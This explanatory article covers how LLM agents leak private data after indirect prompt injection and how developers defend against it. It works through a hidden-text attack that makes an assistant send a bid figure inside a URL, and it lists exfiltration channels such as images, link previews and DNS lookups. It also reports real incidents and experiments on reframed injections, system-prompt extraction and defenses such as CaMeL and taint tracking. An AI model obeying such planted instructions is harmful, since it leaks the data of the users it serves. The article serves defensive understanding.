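# Egress filtering, system-prompt isolation and CVSS-style severity handling against data exfiltration by LLM agents

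## How an agent leaks data after a prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. An *agent* is an LLM that can use tools to do things such as fetch a web page, search a mailbox or run code. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its access to private material, such as the emails it sorts. Agents also read text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Security researchers call it *indirect prompt injection* when the model follows those instructions as if they came from its user or developer, and *exfiltration* when private data then reaches someone with no right to it.

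Developers have three broad defenses against such leaks. Separation keeps trusted instructions and secrets apart from untrusted text. Egress filtering limits what may leave the system and where it may go, using rules enforced outside the model. Severity handling treats a leak like any other software vulnerability, with a public identifier (a CVE), a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a fix. The three defenses act at very different points in a leak, so the steps of the leak need to be explained first.

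### What the model reads and what it can do

At each step, a model works from its *context window*, which Anthropic's Claude documentation (*Context windows*) compares to working memory. The window holds the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, placed at the start), the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, and everything those tools have returned, including documents and images. Material accumulates as the conversation goes on, and the larger Claude windows hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A confidential email the agent has opened can therefore still be in the window when it reads a hostile web page an hour later.

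The model cannot fetch that page by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as the address of a page. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the operation and puts the result into the context window. The model then continues, perhaps with another tool call, until it produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. Conventional software therefore always sits between the model's request and the action, and it can block the request. For most tools, the application's developer controls this software and decides what it blocks. For some, including web search and page fetching, Anthropic runs it on its own servers.

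### Why instructions and data run together

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and programmers largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". He coined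 the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, by analogy with SQL injection.

Instructions and data begin to mix at the first stage of processing, where the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that this conversion assigns one vector to each token, so the word "write" receives the same vector in a developer's instruction and in a stranger's web page. Since instructions and data share most of their vocabulary, their sets of vectors must overlap. This overlap alone does not prove that a model can't tell instructions from data, because later stages combine each vector with its surroundings, including *role tags*, the markers developers use to label text as system prompt, user message or tool output. A model could in principle recover the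 source of the text from these tags.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use role tags to identify the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on those activations. They then took messages that real users had typed and relabeled them as tool output. If the tags had determined the model's internal state, the classifier would have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, the models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text despite its tag. Across four models, the classifier assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to user text and no more than 20% to tool output.

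In tests by Ye and colleagues, an agent was more likely to leak data when a planted command registered more strongly as user text. They gave the agent a web page to summarize and a local file of secrets, then made 1,000 attempts to have it upload the file. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of those where it registered most strongly. The classifiers used to measure this covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models have not been examined.

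Some current models resist injection far better than that. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The testers made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three recent Claude models in a coding agent whose actions an automated check approves or blocks, and none succeeded. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation, and described a malicious software package that he did not think the check could catch. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%, and a real attacker can look for scenarios that the testers did not think of.

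Better labels may not be enough. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden data transfer looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules to prevent this will block transfers the user wants. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to take the payee and the amount from a document that somebody else wrote, so it cannot follow the rule "never act on what a document contains".

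### One leak, step by step

Suppose Dana works for a building contractor and uses an assistant that can search her mailbox and fetch web pages. Its system prompt includes an instruction to keep her mail confidential.

1. In the morning Dana asks what her firm bid for a school building. The assistant finds the email and answers: 412,000 euros. The figure is now in the context window.
2. Later in the same conversation she asks for a summary of a web page that compares hotels near a trade fair. The model produces a tool call, the code fetches the page, and its full text enters the window.
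3. The page contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background. Dana would see nothing there in a browser, but to the model it is text like the rest. The paragraph presents one more task as part of the summary: fetch a second page, at an address that ends with any price from the conversation.
4. The model follows the paragraph and produces a tool call. The address in it belongs to a server that the attacker runs, and it ends in 412000.
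5. The code requests the address.
6. Dana receives a decent summary of the hotels.

The data left at the fifth step, regardless of what the attacker's server sent back. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends the full address to the site, and that sites commonly keep those addresses in their logs. The attacker only has to open the log and read the number. Dana has little chance of noticing, because the request ran in the background and the answer looks normal. In the experiments on a small model reported in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), safety checks on the agent's answers missed 95% of the successful leaks.

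### Three conditions and a confused deputy

Dana's assistant had access to private data, read untrusted content, and had an *outbound channel*, meaning an action that sends data out of the system. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Data leaks this way only when all three conditions hold at once. The attacker's log would contain nothing of value if the assistant had no access to the bid, and the assistant would not have received the attacker's instruction if it hadn't read the hotel page. If it had been unable to fetch a URL, the figure would not have left the system, although the hidden paragraph could still have corrupted the summary.

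A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak the private code. Users also create the combination themselves by adding one connector for mail and another for the web. When researchers reported such leaks in commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route by which data left and left the model as vulnerable to injection as before. Willison regards the outbound route as generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

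Companies keep shipping products that meet all three conditions. In September 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker could put hidden instructions into a public contact form, which Salesforce files as a customer record. When an agent later processed the record routinely, it sent out company names and deal sizes. The attacker needed no login, and the victim did not have to click anything. Zenity's researchers added that any agent with a similar design "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place". *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three ways to make Copilot leak confidential data through an email that the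 victim never opens. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the same product, also started from an email.

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an early case of the same underlying pattern at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

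Hardy said the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the system and the user, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed using a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the user's capability to write the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

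Dana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority to read mail and fetch pages, and it used that authority on behalf of whoever wrote the hotel page, who had none. But the compiler's code at least distinguished the two writes, and lacked only a way to attach the right authority to each. A language model does not reliably distinguish text from different sources. For this reason, David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends focusing mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit the damage once it has followed the wrong instructions.

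### The ways out

Fetching a page is the plainest outbound channel. There are at least four others:

- Page fetches: the agent requests an address that contains the data, as in Dana's case.
- Automatically loaded images: the agent writes an image link with the data in its address, and the program that displays the message requests the image.
- Link previews in chat apps: the agent posts a link, and the app requests it at once to show a title and thumbnail.
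- Name lookups: before contacting a server, a computer looks up the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the name can itself contain the data.
- Writes to shared services: the agent submits a form, posts a comment or uploads a file on a legitimate service where the attacker can read it.

When data leaks through an image or a preview, software other than the agent makes the outbound request, often on the user's device or a chat company's servers. A rule that inspects only the agent's page fetches will therefore miss it. Willison (2024) described the danger of previews in Slack and Discord, crediting the security researcher Johann Rehberger. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a subtler version of the problem in May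 2026. It could email its own user without approval, and Willison noted that the messages could contain external images, so opening one of these messages sent the data out.

In the Agentforce leak, data left through name lookups. These bypassed Salesforce's existing control, which removed links to untrusted sites from the agent's output.

Writes to shared services are hard to filter because the developer has good reason to trust the destination. In January 2026, the email assistant Superhuman leaked the contents of dozens of messages into an attacker's Google Form. Its rules allowed images from Google's document site, and a form on that site stores data sent in the URL. The same month, PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, which were a permitted destination.

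### Where the three defenses act

Separation would act on Dana's assistant before the damage starts. In *channel separation*, the developer marks the hotel page as untrusted, and training teaches the model to treat marked text as information only. This defense depends on the model ignoring the white paragraph, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that such marks reliably make it do so. *Capability isolation* changes what is in the context window. A separate model, which has never seen the bid and has no tool for fetching addresses, reads the hotel page and returns a summary. Even if this model obeys the white paragraph completely, it does not have the bid to send.

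Egress filtering acts later, after the model has produced the tool call but before the code requests the attacker's address. An *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, would stop the request if the attacker's server is not on it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* presents the company's Safe Url check as a measure for cases where the injection has worked. The check is meant to detect when an outgoing request would send information from the conversation to a third party, and it then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. In Dana's case it would have to recognize the 412000 at the end of the address. This sort of filtering does not depend on why the model made the request, but it has to cover every channel. A rule that covers only page fetches would not stop the chat window from loading an image from the same server.

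Severity handling starts when somebody reports the flaw. The company that sells the assistant then has to judge how serious it is, decide how soon to fix it and get the fix to everyone who uses the product. This does not stop any of the six steps or recover Dana's bid, but it can protect the next customer. How well it does so depends partly on how quickly the company acts. Zenity reported the Agentforce flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on August 18.

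## Separating the system prompt from untrusted text

The phrase "system-prompt isolation" can refer to three goals. The first is secrecy, which means outsiders cannot read the system prompt. The second is authority, which means the model follows the system prompt when other text in the context window contradicts it. The third is keeping credentials, such as passwords and access keys, out of the prompt. A developer can achieve any of these without the others, and they protect against different things. Even complete secrecy would not have protected Dana's assistant from the white paragraph on the hotel page, because the paragraph's author only needed the assistant to read the page.

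### Keeping the prompt secret

System prompts tend not to stay secret for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. 新智元's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a hacker known as Pliny extracted the system prompt and tool definitions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and posted them online a little over two hours after the release. The text was 953,659 characters long. The system prompt that Anthropic published for the model the same day was only about 3% as long.

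A system prompt is hard to hide because the model has to read it to follow it, and anything the model has read can appear in its answers. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the problem in its 2025 list for LLM applications. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not be used as a security control. Even when the exact wording stays hidden, attackers can work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds.

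*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that models which never repeat a secret verbatim can still leave statistical traces of hidden material in their answers, and that an attacker can use these traces to infer sensitive facts. The paper focuses mainly on material such as health records and financial documents.

OWASP's main argument is that when a leaked prompt causes harm, the underlying fault is usually something other than the leak. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who reads the prompt can look for ways around the limit, but this works only if the bank relies on the chatbot to apply it. If the bank's own software checks every transaction, the attacker gains very little from reading the prompt. OWASP therefore wants developers to enforce permissions in conventional software, where checks are predictable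 and auditable.

Another reason secrecy does little against exfiltration is that the attacker may not be the user. In a typical prompt leak, the user is the attacker and wants to see something the developer has hidden. Dana is a user who is entitled to see the bid, and she is the victim. Her attacker is a stranger who never spoke to the assistant and has no interest in its system prompt.

OWASP revised the list in August 2026, renaming the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and moving it from seventh to eighth. The entry now covers much more than the system prompt. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, explains that hidden context includes tool descriptions, developer instructions and any policy documents that the application retrieves for the model. OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. For instance, an attacker who knows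 the agent's rules can aim an injection more precisely, and one who knows its tools can see what there is to misuse. The severity of an exposure therefore ranges from informational to critical.

The 2026 text, as Invicti quotes it, still tells practitioners that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret." SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, adds that developers should not store credentials or tokens in the context and should never rely on hidden context alone to control what a user may do.

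### Keeping credentials out of the prompt

Suppose Dana's assistant can also book hotels through a service that requires an access key. A careless developer might put the key in the system prompt and have the model copy it into every booking request. The key would then be in the context window along with the hotel page, and an instruction planted in that page could cause the model to copy the key somewhere else.

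OWASP recommends moving such data to systems that the model does not access directly. In the hotel example, the model would produce a tool call with only the name of the hotel and the dates. The code that carries out the call would then add the key from a separate store. Since the key never enters the context window, no instruction can make the model reveal it. The user loses no functionality, because the model can produce the tool call without the key.

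The model can still misuse the service that the key unlocks. A planted instruction could make it book the wrong hotel, just as the Tymshare compiler used its own authority to overwrite the billing file. The developer also can't hide data the model needs to do its job. Dana asked what her firm had bid, so the assistant had to read the figure. Protecting that figure requires either dividing the work between models differently or using a model that ignores the hotel page's instructions.

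### Giving the prompt authority

The simplest way to give the system prompt authority is to write a warning into it. The developer of Dana's assistant could tell the model to treat web pages as information and never follow instructions in them. Current products still use such warnings. 新智元 reports that the prompt Pliny extracted from Claude Code includes rules for disregarding forged messages that claim to lift Claude's restrictions. But a warning is also text, and nothing forces the model to give it more weight than the web page.

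Delimiters make it clearer which text the warning covers. The developer's code puts a marker before and after the hotel page, and the system prompt identifies everything between the markers as a stranger's text. An attacker who knows the marker can copy it into the page so that the rest of the page seems to lie outside the marked area. To counter this, the developer can delete such copies or choose a new random marker each time. Microsoft uses a related technique called *spotlighting* together with hardened system prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In one form, the code puts an unusual character between all the words of the untrusted text, so an attacker can't end the marked area just by adding a closing marker.

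Separate input roles build the marking into the model's input format. The role tags consist of reserved tokens, so a stranger can't forge one by typing it, as long as the software converts web page text only into ordinary tokens. The model may still give too little weight to the genuine tags, as the tests by Ye and colleagues showed.

Developers therefore train models to respect the tags. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. They trained a model on examples with conflicting instructions from different levels, and rewarded it for following the higher-ranked one. The examples also have to include harmless requests from lower levels, such as a user asking for an answer in French. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore everyone except the developer.

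Chen and colleagues built two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that apply the same idea more narrowly. In StruQ, short for "structured queries", ordinary software puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separate fields and deletes any imitation of the field markers from the data. The researchers then *fine-tune* the model, meaning they continue its training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Some examples contain a planted instruction in the data field, but the correct answer always responds only to the trusted instruction.

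SecAlign keeps the separate fields but trains the model with preference optimization. Each training example pairs an answer that responds to the trusted instruction with one that obeys the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The model therefore learns from examples of what it should avoid, which StruQ's training does not include.

All these methods, from the one-line warning to SecAlign, leave the final decision to the model. Attacks tailored to a particular defense have beaten published defenses that train the model or filter what it reads.

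### An experiment with a fake secret

Many tests of these defenses use planted instructions that are easy to recognize as instructions. Instructions that read like an ordinary part of the user's task are a harder case. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tests this difference experimentally.

Their agent had to summarize a web page. Its context window also held a secret token and a confidentiality policy that allowed it to send the token only to one trusted server and barred it from showing the token to the user. The token was fake and the tools only recorded the agent's requests, so no real data could escape. In each trial, the researchers ran the agent once on a clean page and once on a poisoned page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one. This excluded cases in which the model would have leaked the token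 without an attack.

The researchers first tested ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct orders, hidden text and false urgency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked in none of its 200 trials. Among weaker models, GPT-4o mini leaked in 10% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in 19.5%. Judged only by these attacks, a sufficiently capable model would seem safe.

The researchers then kept the attack's goal but changed how the page presented it. Some pages described the token as a technical detail that a routine request needed to be valid. Others gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted server's. GPT-4o leaked in 40% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 62.5%.

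The 40% is an average over eight pages with very different results. GPT-4o leaked every time on two of them and never on three, one of which was an ordinary attack included for comparison. One page that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini, while another worked on GPT-4o mini in 85% of trials and never on GPT-4o. A developer who switches models may therefore prevent some attacks but become vulnerable to others.

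Rahman and Kim ran the same comparison on four open-weight models. Three leaked far more often under the reframed attacks than under the openly worded ones. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from leaking in 22% of trials to 86.2%. The fourth, Mistral 7B, barely changed, going from 26% to 27.5%.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of one of their strongest attacks, and the success rate on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who picked three of these paraphrases at random would have had about a 96% chance of including one that worked. However, the researchers also wrote 13 new pages, each presenting the token in a way they had not tried before, and none worked in 130 trials. Finding an approach that worked was therefore harder than rewording it afterwards.

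This makes any single success rate hard to interpret. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures only how well a model resists those wordings.

### What the confidentiality policy contributed

The researchers removed the confidentiality policy to test whether GPT-4o had leaked because the reframed pages overcame its reluctance to break the policy. The leak rate on those pages rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the openly worded attacks still failed every time. The setup that produced the 31.9% had produced 40% in an earlier run, which gives an idea of how much the results vary.

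The policy evidently had little effect. Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o ignored the open attacks because they looked unrelated to its task, and followed the reframed ones because they looked like part of it. Consistent with this, GPT-4o never leaked the token when a page called it a credential, even if the rest of the page came from an attack that otherwise worked. The attacker's wording seems to have made GPT-4o more cautious than the developer's policy did.

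A broader policy did help. The researchers listed specific prohibited uses of the token, such as encoding it or writing it to a log, and added that the agent must not pass it on "in any form". Leaks on the reframed pages fell to zero in 120 trials. When they removed only that phrase, the agent leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%), so the list alone gave no visible protection.

A developer could add such a clause in a minute and has little reason not to if the secret never needs to leave. But relying on it would be risky. The researchers had no new attack known to work, so they could not test whether the clause would stop one. The token also played no part in the agent's task, so a total ban did not interfere with it. Dana may well want her assistant to email the bid to the school board, and a rule against passing on prices in any form would prevent that.

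### Testing separate roles and SecAlign

Rahman and Kim tested the stronger forms of separation on Llama 3.1 8B, in a new setup where the model made real tool calls. On the reframed pages, the agent leaked in 21.2% of trials when the policy, task and web page were mixed together, and in 38.8% when the page was in a separate input role. A version of the model trained with SecAlign leaked in 32.5%.

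The safest conclusion from these figures is that neither defense brought leaks anywhere near zero. Taken literally, the figures would also mean that both defenses increased leaks, but the authors warn against this reading because each figure comes from a single run and the order among them may be noise. They put the difference between two identical runs of GPT-4o at about 13 points. This seems to be a mistake, because the runs produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials each, a difference of 13 leaks but only 8 percentage points. The gap between 21.2% and 38.8% is therefore larger than the variation they measured. The warning is still reasonable, because two runs of a different model are a poor guide to how much these results would vary. In the same setup, an agent whose page-reading part never held the secret did not leak on any of the reframed pages.

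To check that they had installed SecAlign correctly, the researchers also gave both versions of the model a standard injection of the kind SecAlign's training covers. The ordinary model followed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. So the defense worked on the attacks it was built for, but its protection did not carry over to the reframed ones. This may be partly because its designers trained it for answering questions about text, while Rahman and Kim used it in an agent with tools. A SecAlign model trained on tool calls might do better.

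### Asking a second model to look for attacks

The researchers gave the reframed attack pages to a separate copy of GPT-4o mini, whose only job was to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reframed pages it saw and raised no false alarms on clean ones. When the same model worked as the agent, it had leaked in 62.5% of trials. The comparison is not quite fair, since the detector's prompt described the behavior to look for, and the researchers call its perfect score an upper bound.

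In its March 2026 essay on agent design, OpenAI says that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, asked for an employee's details, and worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them is like detecting a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary facts. In the restructuring example, it would need information on whether the company was really restructuring and who was entitled to the details.

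### Why ChatGPT held

Rahman and Kim also tested some of their pages on ChatGPT. They put the pages on the public web, gave ChatGPT the fake token in conversation, and then asked it to summarize the pages. ChatGPT kept the token out of its reply in all 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had leaked it every time on some of the same attacks when the researchers used the model through OpenAI's API.

The reason is unknown. ChatGPT may have been running a different model or had a stricter system prompt. Its browsing tool may clean up pages before the model reads them, or a separate classifier may look for injections. A reply to the user may also be the easiest channel to filter. The trials checked only whether the token appeared in that reply, and ChatGPT had no connected service through which it could have sent the token elsewhere. With 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about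 7%. Still, the result shows that a finished product can be much safer than tests of a bare model suggest.

### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The evidence comes largely from *system cards*, the documents developers publish about the testing of a new model. The table gives results from three of Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results in February 2026. The Opus 4.8 results, from May, are in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the Opus 5 results, from July, are in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

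| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
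| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

A model's injection rate depends on the environment. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the rate there rose to 78.6%. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, about 25 attempts would have made success nearly certain, so some combinations of task and attack must have been much harder than others.

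The models themselves have improved. Without safeguards, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had not made generally available at the time. But most of Opus 4.8's protection came from the safeguards that Anthropic adds to the model, which cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. A developer who builds an agent on it without equivalent safeguards should not expect the lower figure.

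In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November.

OpenAI's published results are harder to compare with these. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and only on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. It also gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. For the later GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attack arrives directly in the chat and higher ones when it arrives through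 tools and outside content, as exfiltration attacks usually do. OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the model's safety training makes it refuse, but that count would omit any successful attacks that nobody noticed.

Given these results, the 40% for GPT-4o does not indicate how often a current Claude model would leak. Moving from a 2024 model to a 2026 one probably protects a developer more than any warning in the system prompt would. But the weakness Rahman and Kim found may not have gone away. GPT-4o also scored 0% on their ten openly worded attacks, and the problem appeared only when they changed the framing. They tested none of the newer models, and recommend that researchers repeat the measurement as models change.

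OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving LLMs for its 2026 list, mostly to check the opinions of the practitioners who vote on the ranking. The practitioners put prompt injection first, but Invicti reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP says fewer clean attacks reach the public databases because security teams work hard on injection. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that victims didn't notice the attacks or that the databases filed them under their effects, such as a data leak.

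Even a low success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If the 2.0% rate from the Gray Swan test held for real mailboxes, an attacker who sent 15 poisoned emails to each of 10,000 people could expect to succeed against about 200 people.

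## Keeping secrets away from the component that reads untrusted text

Capability isolation splits the agent so that the part reading untrusted text either cannot access the secret or cannot send it. Channel separation leaves one model with the secret, the untrusted text and the ability to send data, and only labels what the model reads, so a model that ignores the labels can leak anything in its context window.

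### Adding the key outside the model

Credentials are the easiest secrets to isolate, because ordinary code can add them after the model has produced its request, as in the hotel booking. A *credential proxy*, a program between the agent and the network, does this for many services. It adds the right key to each outgoing request and returns only a cleaned-up response, so no key enters the context window.

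The agent still writes the request, including the address. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that a hijacked agent can therefore point a general-purpose proxy at the attacker's server, and the proxy will send the key there. McKerchar proposes a "sealed" tool, which only lets the agent choose an operation, such as listing the firewall rules, and supply its parameters. A separate program holds the key and builds the request to a fixed address. This makes the agent less flexible, since it can't try out a new service until somebody has written a tool for it.

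A proxy can't protect the bid for the school building, which some model has to read. The developer has to decide which model reads it and what else that model can see.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model, or reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the planner's tool calls, stores the results in named variables, and gives the planner only their names.

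Dana's request for a summary of the hotel page would go like this:

1. The controller passes Dana's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the page and names the result $PAGE.
3. The controller fetches the page and stores its text. It tells the planner only that $PAGE is ready.
4. The planner asks for a summary of $PAGE, to be named $SUMMARY.
5. The controller gives the page to the reader, which starts with an empty context window. The reader may well obey the white paragraph, but it has never seen the bid and can't fetch an address.
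6. The planner asks the controller to show $SUMMARY to Dana, and the controller displays the text.

The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the reader recommend the wrong hotel. The attacker could also use the summary to persuade Dana to paste private data into a website, a risk that Willison thought the design could not remove. The planner treats whatever Dana types as trusted, so she would bypass the arrangement if she copied hostile text into the chat.

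Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the reader's output. If the reader only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can pass the answer to the planner after checking that it is one of them, because a fixed category name can't contain a planted instruction.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and worse to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection.

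### The planner/reader test

Rahman and Kim built a simple version of this split with Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which SecAlign had failed to stop the reframed attacks. The planner made the tool calls without seeing the web page, which was summarized by a reader that never had access to the token. The agent leaked the token in none of 80 trials on the reframed pages. It still completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, where a task counted as complete if the summary named the main things on the page.

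The design largely guarantees the zero leaks in these 80 trials. The attacker's text reached only the reader, which did not have the token and so could not leak it, whatever the wording. The trials can confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly, but they reveal almost nothing about the model's resistance to attack. Rahman and Kim make this point themselves and consider another result more informative, which is that the planner slipped once in 100 trials with openly worded attacks. The planner holds the token and can send it, so it can still make a mistake. They also report zero leaks in those 100 trials, so the slip may not have been a full leak.

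This design also suits summarizing a page, because the planner can set every step before the page is opened and no later tool call needs content from it.

### When the reader supplies the address

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send the bid to the architect, whose email address is in the meeting notes. The planner can't read the notes, so it leaves the address to the reader:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
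bid = read_file("school bid")
address = ask_reader("Find the architect's email address", notes)
send_email(address, bid)
```

Anyone who can write in the notes can plant an instruction that makes the reader return a different address. Every step then runs as planned, and the bid goes to the attacker. Google DeepMind researchers described this gap in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to close it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first defense he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

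In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, much like the four lines above, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so the interpreter can tell that the address came from the notes.

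Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that uses the tags to allow or deny the call. The policy for sending email might require every recipient to already have permission to read the attachment. The attacker doesn't have that permission, so the interpreter stops the email or asks Dana about it, without needing to detect that the instruction in the notes is an attack.

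CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after many resource-intensive steps. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, their system shows that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The check covers rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a drastic action. It only approximates how loops behave, so it can reject safe plans.

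### Taint tracking

CaMeL's tags are a form of *taint tracking*, which labels data by origin and carries the labels through every step. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version with two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, and only people who could read both of two documents may read anything derived from them.

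Taint tracking can work even when a single model reads everything. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. The agent reads a public report containing a planted instruction, follows the instruction and opens a private file. The framework then marks the whole run as private. When the agent tries to post the file's contents as a public comment, the framework blocks the call because the comment tool accepts only public data. Encoding the contents would not help the attacker, since the label depends on what the model has read, not on what its output looks like.

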